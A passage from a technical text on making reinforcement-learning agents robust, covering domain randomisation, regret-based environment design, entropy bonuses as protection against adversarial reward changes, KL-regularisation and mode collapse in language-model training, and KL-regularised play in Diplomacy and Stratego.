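Ordinary randomisation nearly doubled the average return. Concentrating on the worst 10% of runs then reduced that average by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. Using only the worst 5% lowered both figures, perhaps because each update was then based on just 12 runs.

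Rajeswaran and colleagues trained another policy with the torso mass fixed and everything else varied. It was still robust to a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass also varied in training.

### Choosing environments by regret

Preparing for the worst case can fail when some environments are impossible. Suppose we add a frictionless floor on which no robot can walk. Both policies score 0 there, so their worst cases are equal. If we also train an adversary to choose the floor on which the policy scores lowest, the adversary can always choose the frictionless one, and the policy learns nothing.

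Regret avoids this problem. A policy's regret in an environment is the best score any policy could get there minus the policy's own score. The table uses assumed best possible scores of 100 on the rough floor and 60 on the slippery one.

| Floor | Best possible score | A's score | B's score | A's regret | B's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | 100 | 100 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Slippery | 60 | 0 | 45 | 60 | 15 |
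| Frictionless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The impossible floor no longer matters, because regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible score, and neither policy could have done better there. B's largest regret is 55 and A's is 60, so B is narrowly preferable. If the best possible score on the slippery floor were 50 instead, A's largest regret would fall to 50 and A would be preferable.

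*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) introduces PAIRED, a method that estimates the best possible score, which is usually unknown, by training a second agent. An adversary designs an environment, such as a maze, and two agents each attempt it several times. The protagonist is the agent to be made robust, and the antagonist works with the adversary. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average. The adversary and the antagonist receive rewards for increasing this difference, and the protagonist for reducing it.

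The adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. Faster solutions score higher, so the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to design a harder one. Dennis and colleagues proved that if training reaches a Nash equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist are jointly playing a best response, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. Training does not always reach such an equilibrium.

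The researchers tested the protagonist on human-designed mazes. It solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their score succeeded in 10% and 0% of trials, and agents trained with domain randomisation solved neither maze. Randomly placed blocks rarely form long walls, so these agents had hardly ever seen anything like a maze, even though their training could in principle have produced one.

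Later methods keep a store of environments and return to those with high estimated regret. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, compared two of these methods, PLR and ACCEL, with domain randomisation and their own method, PATH. PATH gradually makes each environment harder, moving on only when the agent has solved the current version. It later concentrates on areas of high regret.

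| Method | Random grid layouts solved | Random walking terrains solved |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 95.0% | 1% |
| PLR | 97.7% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | 4% |
| PATH | 99.4% | 11% |

Domain randomisation already performed close to the limit on random grid layouts, which resemble its training environments. The differences were larger on the walking terrains, most of which were too hard for any of the trained policies. On the grid layouts, PATH never reached the stage where it uses regret, so its advantage there came from gradually increasing the difficulty.

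### Which variation to add

The designer still has to decide what can vary. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of varying scenes and objects separately. They started with a general-purpose policy that picked up objects in simulated homes about 30% of the time. They trained it further on picking up either a box in up to 16 scenes or as many as eight different objects, each in one scene. They then tested it on eight unseen scenes and eight unseen objects.

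One of the two training methods fine-tuned the policy on its own successful attempts, and the other left the policy unchanged but learned to choose the best of several actions it proposed. Training on more scenes raised success on unseen scenes by 31 percentage points with fine-tuning and 36.5 points with action selection. On unseen objects, both methods did worse than the original policy, although action selection recovered as the number of scenes grew.

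Training on eight tasks with varied scenes gave 6.6 points more success on unseen scenes, and training on eight tasks with varied objects gave 9.4 points more on unseen objects. Korniak and colleagues also tried a third method, which trains the policy towards actions with high estimated value. With it, only training on varied objects improved on the original policy in both tests.

A new scene mostly changes what the robot sees, while a new object often needs a different grasp. Variety therefore seems to help most when it requires the kind of behaviour change that the agent will need later. Even then it has limits, as further tests with methods that estimate the value of actions showed. Training on spatulas helped more with knives, which need a similar grasp, than training on boxes did. An average over all the tests would have hidden these differences, and *Physical AI* recommends reporting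 results for separate groups of conditions as well as overall.

An agent can benefit from training on conditions beyond those it will face in use, even when the designer knows exactly what those will be. Park, Kwon and Kim (2026) found this in *Scheduling of Variable-Speed Pumped Storage via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, which simulated a power plant that stores energy by pumping water uphill. One agent commits to an hourly schedule a day ahead, and another adjusts the plant's output every five minutes. The researchers trained one version of the five-minute agent only on 2,000 schedules from the day-ahead agent, the kind it would handle in use. They trained another version on those schedules and seven artificial kinds, including random ones and a completely idle day.

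The version with the wider mix earned $260 more per day overall, and $261 more on the partner's own schedules, where the specialised version should have had the advantage. It also earned more on all seven kinds of schedule that gave the agent any freedom to act, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But every comparison used the same two trained policies, so one may have had a luckier training run. The electricity prices were also synthetic.

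The extra schedules were artificial, but Park and colleagues built each one so that the plant could physically carry it out. If the result holds more widely, designers have a reason to keep other conditions in training even when they know how the agent will be used.

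## Entropy bonuses and robustness to disturbance

Domain randomisation prepares a policy for change by varying its environment. An entropy bonus leaves the environment alone and pays the policy for varying its own actions. This approach, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, maximises

E[Σ (*r*(*s*, *a*) + *αH*(*π*(·|*s*)))],

where the sum runs over the steps of an episode, *H* is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state *s*, and the coefficient *α* sets how much reward a unit of entropy is worth. With *α* at 0, this is the ordinary objective.

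### How the coefficient changes behaviour

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) illustrate the results of *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* with a choice between an action worth 2 and an action worth 1. An agent trained in the ordinary way would always choose the first. The best maximum-entropy policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(*r*/*α*).

| Coefficient *α* | Probability of the better action | Average reward | Entropy |
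|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 1.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 55.0% | 1.55 | 0.69 |

The effect of *α* on the policy depends on the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing *α* by ten, so a value of *α* that strongly affects the policy in one task may have almost no effect in another.

In longer tasks, an action's value also includes later rewards and entropy bonuses, and this total is called its soft value. A policy trained on soft values can be nearly deterministic where one action is much better than the rest, and random where several are about equally good. In a navigation test by Eysenbach and Levine, a policy of this kind kept to a narrow range of actions while passing penalised areas, then varied its path in the open. It often got around an obstacle they added later. A standard policy with random noise added to its actions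 could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the penalised areas.

Randomness can also help when the agent does not know its goal. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars. Suppose it is in the left jar with probability 80%, and the agent repeats the same policy until it finds the cookie, with no memory of earlier tries. If the agent always looks left, it will never find a cookie in the right jar. The best policy looks in each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the cookie is there, so it looks left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 tries on average. Maximum-entropy training finds this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of the probability that it holds the cookie. An agent with a memory could look left and then right, which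 takes only 1.2 tries on average.

### A hidden adversary that changes the rewards

For the first of their 2021 theorems, Eysenbach and Levine imagined an adversary who changes the rewards after seeing the policy. They proved that the policy's maximum-entropy score equals its expected reward after the worst change the adversary can make within a certain set. Raising the score therefore also raises this worst-case reward.

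Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out what this adversary does. They measure a policy's randomness by its KL divergence from an even mix of all the actions. This differs from entropy only by a constant, so the best policy stays the same. If the adversary takes Δ(*a*) off the reward for action *a*, the changes must satisfy

average of exp(Δ(*a*)/*α*) ≤ 1,

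where the average is over all the actions in a state. The adversary can therefore cut one reward only by raising another. The worst change is

Δ(*a*) = *α* log[*π*(*a*) / *π*₀(*a*)],

where *π*₀ is the even mix. The same formula holds for a KL penalty towards an uneven reference policy.

In the choice between rewards of 2 and 1, with *α* at 1, the adversary takes 0.38 off the better action and adds 0.62 to the worse one. Both are then worth 1.62, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. If the agent always takes the better action, the adversary can raise the reward for the unused action and in exchange cut the other reward by almost 0.69, to about 1.31. Mixing the actions lowers the average reward without the adversary from 2 to 1.73, but raises the worst case from 1.31 to 1.62.

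Brekelmans and colleagues also computed the adversary's reward changes in a small grid world, where the agent earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping in water. In the square to the left of the pill, the adversary cut the reward for moving right and raised the rewards for moving up or down towards the water. The policy with the strongest regularisation could withstand the largest cuts, although its regularised score was lower. The policy with the weakest regularisation was almost deterministic and could withstand only small changes.

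This analysis corrected two odd results in the 2021 paper, which used plain entropy without the even mix. In that paper, the worst change never lowered a reward, and a larger coefficient seemed to make a policy less robust. With the even mix included, a larger coefficient lets the adversary change the rewards by more. In the two-action example, it can lower a single reward by at most *α* log 2, which is 0.14 when *α* is 0.2 and 3.47 when *α* is 5.

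The guarantee does not cover every change in the rewards, because the adversary is not allowed to lower both at once. If both fall by 0.2, the mixed policy earns 1.53, less than the guaranteed minimum of 1.62.

A designer who wants protection against particular rewards must therefore find a substitute reward whose protected set contains them all. Eysenbach and Levine tried this on ten problems, each with five actions and five possible reward functions. The resulting policies averaged 91% of the best possible worst-case reward, compared with 60% for a policy that chose each action with equal probability.

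### The guarantee for changed dynamics

A robot is more likely to meet a slippery floor than an adversary who edits its rewards. The second theorem covers changes in the dynamics, but its guarantee is weaker and requires a different training reward. The original reward *r* must always be positive. For an episode of *T* steps, the agent trains on the pessimistic reward

*r̄* = (1/*T*) log *r*(*s*, *a*) + *H*(*s*′|*s*, *a*),

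where *s*′ is the next state. The logarithm makes very low rewards count heavily. The second term favours places where the outcome is already random, which should be harder for an adversary to exploit. If the dynamics are equally random everywhere, this term is constant and the designer can drop it. Otherwise, computing it requires a good model of the dynamics.

Let *J* be a policy's maximum-entropy score with the pessimistic reward under the original dynamics. Eysenbach and Levine proved that the policy's score with the original reward is at least *T* exp(*J*) under any altered dynamics in a certain set.

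The proof first rewrites the expected reward under altered dynamics as an average over episodes from the original environment, weighting each episode by how much more or less likely the alteration makes it. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so taking logarithms gives a lower bound in which the changes appear as extra terms added to the reward. The problem then resembles the earlier one with an adversary who changes rewards. Solving for the worst changes leaves the logarithm of the reward and the entropy of the next state, which together make up the pessimistic reward, and the entropy of the action, which is the entropy bonus.

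The size of the set depends on a budget *ε*, which limits how much less likely the adversary can make the original transitions. The adversary can spend it on large changes in a few states or small changes in many. For discrete actions and states, Eysenbach and Levine proved that

*ε* ≥ *T* × E[*H*(*π*(·|*s*))].

A policy that chooses evenly among four actions for 50 steps therefore has a budget of at least 50 log 4, or about 69. A larger coefficient makes the policy more random, which raises the minimum budget.

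That minimum may still be too small to cover a realistic disturbance. In one of the paper's worked examples, states and actions are numbers between −10 and 10, and the adversary shifts each next state by *β* while making it noisier. Each step uses ½*β*² plus a constant of the adversary's budget, and the constant is larger than log 20, the highest entropy any policy can have over this range of actions. The policy's entropy alone therefore never guarantees a large enough budget for even the smallest such shift.

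*State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Ashlag, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proved that no entropy bonus can exactly match the worst case over altered dynamics. If every action in every state earns the same reward, the total is the same however the dynamics change, so the correct adjustment for the worst case is zero. But an entropy bonus depends on the policy and not on the reward, so it adds the same amount here as in a task where the dynamics matter.

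### Tests with obstacles, moved targets and changed masses

Eysenbach and Levine tested robustness with a simulated arm that pushes a puck to a goal. They trained two policies with the same program and no obstacles, one with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and the other with 0.00001. They then placed three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, between the puck and the goal and ran each policy for 100 episodes. The policy with the larger coefficient had learned many routes and often pushed the puck around the blocks. The other policy always used the same route and almost always hit the blocks.

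In a second test, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. All the policies did well when the puck stayed put, but only the one with the largest coefficient also did well with larger displacements. So in practice, an entropy bonus gives little robustness unless its coefficient is fairly large.

They also tested a robot arm that inserts a peg into a hole, using a search algorithm to find the worst direction to move the hole. Policies trained with and without the bonus both succeeded almost every time after small movements. When the hole moved by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the policy trained with the bonus still succeeded, and beyond that both failed.

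The researchers then compared the entropy bonus with two methods designed for robustness, PR-MDP and NR-MDP, which train the agent alongside an adversary that interferes with it. The tests used simulated walking robots whose masses differed from those in training, with five training runs per method and 30 test episodes per run. An entropy bonus with a large coefficient did at least as well as either method and was much simpler to use.

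The entropy bonus had the advantage of a newer learning algorithm, so Eysenbach and Levine also tried to improve the competing methods with larger networks, a second estimate of each action's value, or five times as much exploration noise. These changes made little difference, except that PR-MDP with larger networks became the best method for the heaviest versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot.

Another of their tests is weaker evidence. On four control tasks, they applied the worst-case reward change from the first theorem, and only the maximum-entropy policies scored well. But the expected reward after that change is the original reward plus the policy's entropy, which is almost exactly what those policies were trained to maximise.

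### Jitter along one route

An entropy bonus rewards an agent for acting randomly, but this does not always make it take different routes. Suppose an agent can reach its goal by going left or right around a building. If both routes have the same soft value, it takes each half the time. If the left route's soft value is 5 higher and *α* is 1, it goes right in only 0.7% of episodes. It may still vary its movements along the left route, but a locked gate there will stop almost every attempt.

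Ashlag and colleagues compared this kind of bonus with one for state entropy, which rewards the agent for visiting a wide range of states. For each bonus, they used the largest coefficient that reduced performance on the original task by less than 5%. They trained the agents to cross an empty grid between opposite corners, then added obstacles. With a large wall in the way, the agents trained for state entropy reached the goal far more often than those trained for action entropy alone. With small obstacles scattered over the grid, both bonuses helped, and action entropy alone did slightly better.

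Agents with a state-entropy bonus also did much better in a puck-pushing task when a wall blocked the usual route, while agents with only an action-entropy bonus often failed. This seems to conflict with the 2021 result, in which an action-entropy bonus was enough to get the puck around the blocks. The two experiments used different learning algorithms, obstacles and ways of choosing the coefficient, any of which could explain the difference. In the building example, a larger coefficient or a smaller gap in value between the two routes would be enough to make the agent use both routes instead of just jittering along one.

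State entropy is harder to estimate than action entropy because it depends on where the agent goes over many episodes. When Ashlag and colleagues estimated it from only a few episodes, rewarding it could make agents less robust than rewarding action entropy did. An agent can achieve high state entropy within each episode by taking the same long detour, which leaves it with only one route. Another way to keep several routes is to give the policy an extra input that selects among them.

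### Bad actions and lost precision

A policy trained with an entropy bonus gives every action some probability, however bad the action is. If one action is worth 5 more than each of 99 others and *α* is 1, the policy chooses that action only 60% of the time.

The bonus also doesn't account for risk. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 10, while a risky one gives 22 with probability 90% and −100 with probability 10%, for an average of 9.8. An agent trained without the bonus chooses the safe action. With *α* at 1, the maximum-entropy policy takes the risky action 45% of the time, and the average of its worst 5% of outcomes is about −89 instead of 10. Ashlag and colleagues proved that, for any positive coefficient, this loss can be arbitrarily large, depending on the task.

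A designer can remove the randomness after training by always using the policy's most likely or average action. Eysenbach and Levine noted in 2019 that many papers on maximum-entropy methods test their policies this way. However, the robustness theorems apply to the random policy, and a deterministic version may go back to a single route.

Removing the randomness also does not help if the bonus has led training to the wrong behaviour. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with a two-step task. The agent first moves to a good state or a bad one, then chooses a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 gives a reward of 1 and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1.

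The best policy goes to the good state and chooses a number near 0. But it must then keep to a tenth of the available range, which gives it an entropy of log 0.2, or −1.61. (Entropy can be negative for continuous actions.) In the bad state, the agent loses nothing by choosing at random over the whole range, which has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. With *α* at 1, and a discount factor of 0.99 for the second step, the soft values are

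good state: 0.99 × (1 − 1.61) ≈ −0.60

bad state: 0.99 × (−1 + 0.69) ≈ −0.30.

The bad state therefore looks better. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to go there, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the researchers ran without an entropy bonus, learned to avoid it. More training would not help SAC, because it had already maximised its objective, which favoured the bad state. Zhang and colleagues proved that adding suitable intermediate states to any task with continuous actions can make the best maximum-entropy policy as bad as the worst policy in the original task, without changing the policy that earns the most reward.

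They found a similar problem in tasks that require precise control. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle along a path, flying a quadcopter and walking with a small four-legged robot. SAC could fly the quadcopter when the controls were simplified, but always failed when it had to set the speed of each of the four rotors. When the vehicle was about to leave its path, only a small range of steering and braking actions would bring it back, and the entropy bonus made other actions look better.

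SAC did better than PPO on three other tasks, including one with a wall between the agent and its goal. The PPO agent got stuck in front of the wall because moving straight towards the goal brought an immediate reward, while the SAC agent explored enough to find a way around.

Zhang and colleagues then changed SAC to estimate each action's value both with and without the entropy bonus, and to ignore the bonus wherever the two estimates differed greatly. This mostly corrected SAC's mistakes with the vehicle and the quadcopter. Automatically tuning one coefficient for the whole task helped in some of the precise tasks, but SAC still did not outperform PPO. The state-by-state correction would be hard to use in larger tasks because it requires comparing the two estimates across the whole range of actions in each state.

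## KL regularisation towards a reference policy

KL regularisation pulls a policy towards a chosen reference, such as the model before reinforcement learning or an imitation of human players. Some of the reference's variety can then survive training, but how much depends on the rewards and the strength of the penalty. An entropy bonus instead pulls the policy towards an even mix of all its actions, which is a poor target for a language model because nearly every possible string of words is nonsense.

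### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single decision with possible outcomes *y*, training maximises

E[*R*(*y*)] − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref),

where *R* is the reward, *π*ref is the reference policy and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

*π*\*(*y*) = *π*ref(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *R*(*y*) = *β* log[*π*\*(*y*)/*π*ref(*y*)] + *β* log *Z*. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the reference terms cancel and leave

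*β* log *Z* − *β* KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*).

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so *π*\* is the unique optimum.

*Z* also cancels when we compare two outcomes:

*π*\*(*y*₁) / *π*\*(*y*₂) = [*π*ref(*y*₁) / *π*ref(*y*₂)] × exp([*R*(*y*₁) − *R*(*y*₂)]/*β*).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses this ratio to show that the best policy may have little variety. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference, and one earns 0.01 more reward. With *β* at 0.001, a common setting for language models, the odds in favour of the better answer are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

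Now suppose two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, but the reference policy is nine times as likely to give the first. The exponential is then 1, so the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every value of *β*. For example, if the reference policy gives the first answer 9% of the time, the second 1% and a wrong answer otherwise, the best policy with a small *β* makes both correct answers about ten times more common, giving them about 90% and 10% of the time.

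When two answers differ in both reward and starting probability, *β* determines which one the policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a case in which the reference was about 6.7 times more likely to give an answer with a reward of 0.75 than one with a reward of 1. The formula makes the two equally likely when *β* is about 0.13. In the simulation, the policy favoured the lower-reward answer when *β* was 0.15 and the higher-reward answer when it was 0.10.

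### Why nonzero probability does not prevent collapse

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) train one language model to write plausible errors into mathematical solutions and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. They use the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that the first model cannot collapse onto a few outputs. The exponential in the formula is always positive, so if the reference gives every action some probability, the best policy does too.

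Both papers have the mathematics right. In the first example above, the worse answer keeps a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so a user who asks for 100 answers has less than a 0.5% chance of seeing it. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy diverse only if all the high-reward answers are likely, which is a much stricter test than whether those answers are possible. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the policy concentrates on the highest rewards as the penalty weakens.

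Training can lose more variety than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for each. They tried several penalty strengths, and all but one run ended up producing a single answer. Most settled on 1, which was more likely under the original model. The rest settled on 2, contrary to the formula, under which the answer that started out less likely should remain less likely when rewards are equal.

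Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the way the policy learns. They show that if training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the log-odds between outcomes *i* and *j* change at the rate

*pᵢaᵢ* − *pⱼaⱼ*,

where *p* is an outcome's current probability and *a* is its reward minus the current average. When two answers are equally good and better than average, the more common one therefore gains faster. Starting from the 9%, 1% and 90% in the earlier example, the odds between the two correct answers grow from 9 to 1 to about 240 to 1 by the time 99% of answers are correct.

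A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 9 to 1 with a strength proportional to *β*. If *β* is very small, training may stop long before the policy recovers.

### Adjusting the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a repair called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It picks the good answer that the reference finds most likely, *z*, and gives every other good answer the reward

*R*(*z*) + *β* (log *π*ref(*z*) − log *π*ref(*y*)).

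The addition exactly cancels the reference's preference, so the best policy makes all good answers equally likely. With *β* at 0.01, the rarer answer in the 9-to-1 example needs a reward of only 1.022 instead of 1. The designer sets the threshold for a good answer, so MARA can also make answers equally likely when their original rewards differ.

In the task with answers 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs learned to give both about equally often. The gains were smaller in a search for drug-like molecules. On one task, the average number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834, but the number of substantially different structures did not increase.

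Sinha and colleagues instead divide each outcome's reward by how often the policy currently produces it. Outcomes then gain no advantage from being common, and the policy converges to producing each one with probability proportional to its reward. They added this inverse probability scaling to GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same question. They tested it on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions.

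| Share of valid solutions found | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean programs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The scaling also raised the number of unique molecules scoring above 0.85 on one drug-discovery task from 418 to 1,580. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA raised it from 1,614 to 1,796 at the same threshold. The two papers used the same baseline algorithm but got very different baseline counts, so these results do not show which repair is better.

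Making probability proportional to reward is risky when there are many mediocre outcomes. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a hundred others have a reward of 0.1 each, the policy chooses the best one only 9% of the time. The method also has to estimate how common each outcome is from a small group of samples. In the causal puzzles, the share of solutions found fell to 17.6% with groups of four samples.

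A policy can reach varied outcomes while using only a few ways to reach each one. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by seven. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus went almost exclusively to the destination with 35 paths. With inverse probability scaling, the policy continued to reach both destinations but took only a few of the paths to each. An agent trained this way could still fail if something blocked its usual paths.

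### Changing the divergence

As derived above, training with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(*π* ‖ *π*\*). This heavily penalises a policy for producing outcomes that *π*\* makes very unlikely, but only mildly for leaving out some of the likely ones. The forward KL divergence, KL(*π*\* ‖ *π*), does the opposite. It becomes very large if the policy almost never produces an outcome that *π*\* often would.

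Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, argue that this choice of divergence is the real cause of lost diversity. Their target distribution removes the original model's wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions, which is also the limit of *π*\* as *β* approaches 0. They train towards it with a family of divergences whose parameter *α* ranges from forward KL at 0 to reverse KL at 1.

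They tested this on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems and tested it on 200 others. GRPO solved many more theorems than the original model with one attempt at each, but the original model solved more with 16. For one theorem, all 16 of GRPO's proofs were identical. Training with *α* at 0.25 solved the most theorems within 256 attempts, while values close to 1 did about as well as GRPO on the first attempt.

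GX-Chen and colleagues dispute the usual account of the two divergences. If a policy is flexible enough to match its target exactly, the optimum is the same under either divergence, because both are zero there. They attribute the problem to the target, and the target used by Kruszewski and colleagues does still contain the original 9-to-1 preference.

The disagreement arises partly because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the policy that perfect training would reach, while the Lean experiment shows the policies that real training produced. All the settings of *α* had the same target but produced different policies, so the choice of divergence mattered in practice. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether this is because the network cannot represent the target or because training takes a different course.

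A designer can also use forward KL for the penalty itself, replacing KL(*π* ‖ *π*ref) with KL(*π*ref ‖ *π*). GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy is then

*π*(*y*) = *β* *π*ref(*y*) / (Λ − *R*(*y*)),

where Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two equally rewarded answers again keep their 9-to-1 odds. But the formula has no exponential, so small differences in reward matter much less. In the example with a gap of 0.01 and *β* at 0.001, the odds are about 20 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1.

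Another option is to change the reference policy. *SAGE* reshapes it to encourage less common lines of reasoning where several seem plausible. It keeps the KL penalty because a model without one may exploit flaws in its reward.

### Training on a distribution of reward functions

In their 2026 paper on reward uncertainty, GX-Chen and colleagues replace the single reward with a distribution of reward functions. Averaging these functions would still favour one answer, so their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), also scores answers as a set. The policy generates *n* answers, and the set's score under each reward function is the score of its best answer.

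Take the earlier example, in which 60% of users want answer A and 40% want answer B. If the agent gives A with probability *p* and each user sees two independent answers, the share of satisfied users is

0.6 [1 − (1 − *p*)²] + 0.4 [1 − *p*²].

This is highest when *p* is 0.6, which satisfies 76% of users, compared with 60% for always giving A. With three answers per user, the best *p* falls to about 0.55. The benefit depends on users seeing more than one answer.

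If the reward functions are equally likely and each rewards a different answer, the policy that maximises this objective gives every rewarded answer the same probability. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that this holds for any *n* of 2 or more, however many answers there are. But a very large *n* slows learning, because almost any varied policy then produces every rewarded answer at least once, and the objective hardly distinguishes between such policies.

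One experiment used four reward functions to train a model on mathematics problems. Each function rewarded correct answers of a different length. After ordinary training, the model mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. With ROSA, it produced answers of all four lengths and solved as many problems overall.

### From varied answers to robustness

Finding more proofs or molecules shows that a model's answers are varied, but the tests in Lean, HypoSpace and drug discovery used the same kinds of task as training. A few other experiments changed the task or the judge.

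Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries. On training questions that the model could already answer in at least six of eight attempts, their method penalises it for drifting from its original answers. The penalty uses either forward KL or the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. On harder questions, the model learns from the reward alone. The researchers then tested it on similar queries, on queries from another collection, Spider, and on mathematics, which was not part of this training.

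| Training | Similar queries, one attempt | Similar queries, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, 8 to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

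Reverse KL preserved some variety on similar queries but did worse on mathematics than training with no penalty. With forward KL or Jensen-Shannon, the model kept its original mathematical ability but hardly improved on it. This is robustness in the sense of not forgetting. The new methods also treated easy questions differently from hard ones, so the choice of divergence may not explain the whole gap.

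Applying the Jensen-Shannon penalty to every question preserved more variety, and the model solved 76.6% of similar queries within 16 attempts. But its success rate on the first attempt fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. A designer would therefore need to know whether users will try many answers or only one.

In a smaller test of robustness from the MARA experiments, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot with one reward model, a network that predicts how good an answer is, and scored it with another on new questions. The chatbot scored 1.28 when trained with an ordinary algorithm, 1.45 with MARA using reverse KL, and 1.60 with MARA using forward KL. During training, both MARA versions scored slightly lower than the ordinary algorithm, which suggests they relied less on the quirks of the first reward model. The standard errors were about 0.1, so the evidence for the gain with reverse KL is weak.

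ROSA tests robustness to faulty rewards most directly. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with a panel of eight judges, of which six, three or one had the correct answer. The model was not told which judges were reliable. ROSA did better than ordinary training and than methods that penalise disagreement between judges. The model trained with ROSA also solved more problems from AIME 2025, a competition it had not seen, when it had several attempts.

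*Beyond Mode Collapse*, which also trains a model to match a target distribution, reports a 2.3% improvement over GRPO on tasks outside the training domain. All these experiments changed the questions or the judges, but none trained an opponent to find the finished model's weaknesses.

### Human-like play in Diplomacy

In games with other people, staying close to a reference policy can be useful even if it reduces variety. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players form alliances and reveal their moves at the same time. A player who expects strange moves from the others will coordinate badly with them. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin et al., 2021) found this problem in DORA, an agent trained by self-play without human data, whose way of playing was incompatible with that of agents trained from human games.

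Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an alternative called piKL in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. They first train a network to imitate human players. When choosing a move, each simulated player then maximises

*u* − *λ* KL(*π* ‖ *τ*),

where *u* is the expected result, *τ* is the human-imitating policy and *λ* is the strength of the penalty. The best reply has the same form as before, *τ* multiplied by exp(*u*/*λ*) and normalised. A player may therefore avoid a human blunder that costs a lot, but will follow human habits when several moves are about equally good. In Diplomacy without messages between players, piKL predicted human moves as accurately as pure imitation did and played much better.

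*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends piKL to self-play training. The method draws *λ* from a range so that the simulated players differ in how closely they follow human habits, while the agent itself uses a small *λ* to play strongly. Two versions of the agent, Diplodocus, played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants. Both had higher average scores than every human who played more than two games.

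AlphaStar, an agent for the video game StarCraft II, also used a KL penalty to stay close to human play. The Diplomacy tournament shows that an agent kept close to human play can cope with a variety of people, but not how it would do against someone who could practise against it thousands of times.

### A moving reference in Stratego

Stratego is a two-player board game in which each player hides the identity of their pieces. A predictable player gives this information away, so good play requires bluffing and some randomness. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, an agent trained to play Stratego without data from human games. The reference policy was an earlier version of the agent's own policy.

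Ordinary self-play can cycle endlessly, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepNash's method, regularised Nash dynamics, changes the rewards so that a player loses

*η* log[*π*(*a*) / *π*ref(*a*)]

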